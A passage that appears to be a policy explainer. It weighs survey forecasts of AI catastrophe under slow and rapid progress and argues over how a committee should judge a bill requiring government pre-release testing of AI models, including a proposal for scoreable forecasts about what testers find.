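
| By | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A government should take these probabilities seriously, but they are much lower than "will" suggests. Base rates do not help much, because no AI system before now could have killed a tenth of humanity. The committee should also allow for the interests of safety groups, which raise money by warning of danger, and of any AI company that would gain from a law its competitors found harder to obey.

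The survey's paired forecasts compare slow progress with rapid progress, rather than outcomes with and without the bill. A 30-day test would not reduce rapid progress to the pace of the slow scenario, so supporters cannot credit the bill with the whole 8-point difference by 2100. Some of that difference may also be due to things other than speed, because people who imagine rapid progress may also imagine weaker governments or more reckless companies.

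The supporter can fairly say that nobody should wait for a catastrophe to score a forecast about it. A better forecast, which could be scored within a year, is whether government testers will find a serious danger that the developer missed. The committee could ask both sides for a probability, then have the testers examine the next ten models whose developers volunteer. If the supporter said 80 percent and the testers found nothing, that would count against the law. It would count in the law's favor if the opponent said 5 percent and the testers found a serious danger in the third model.
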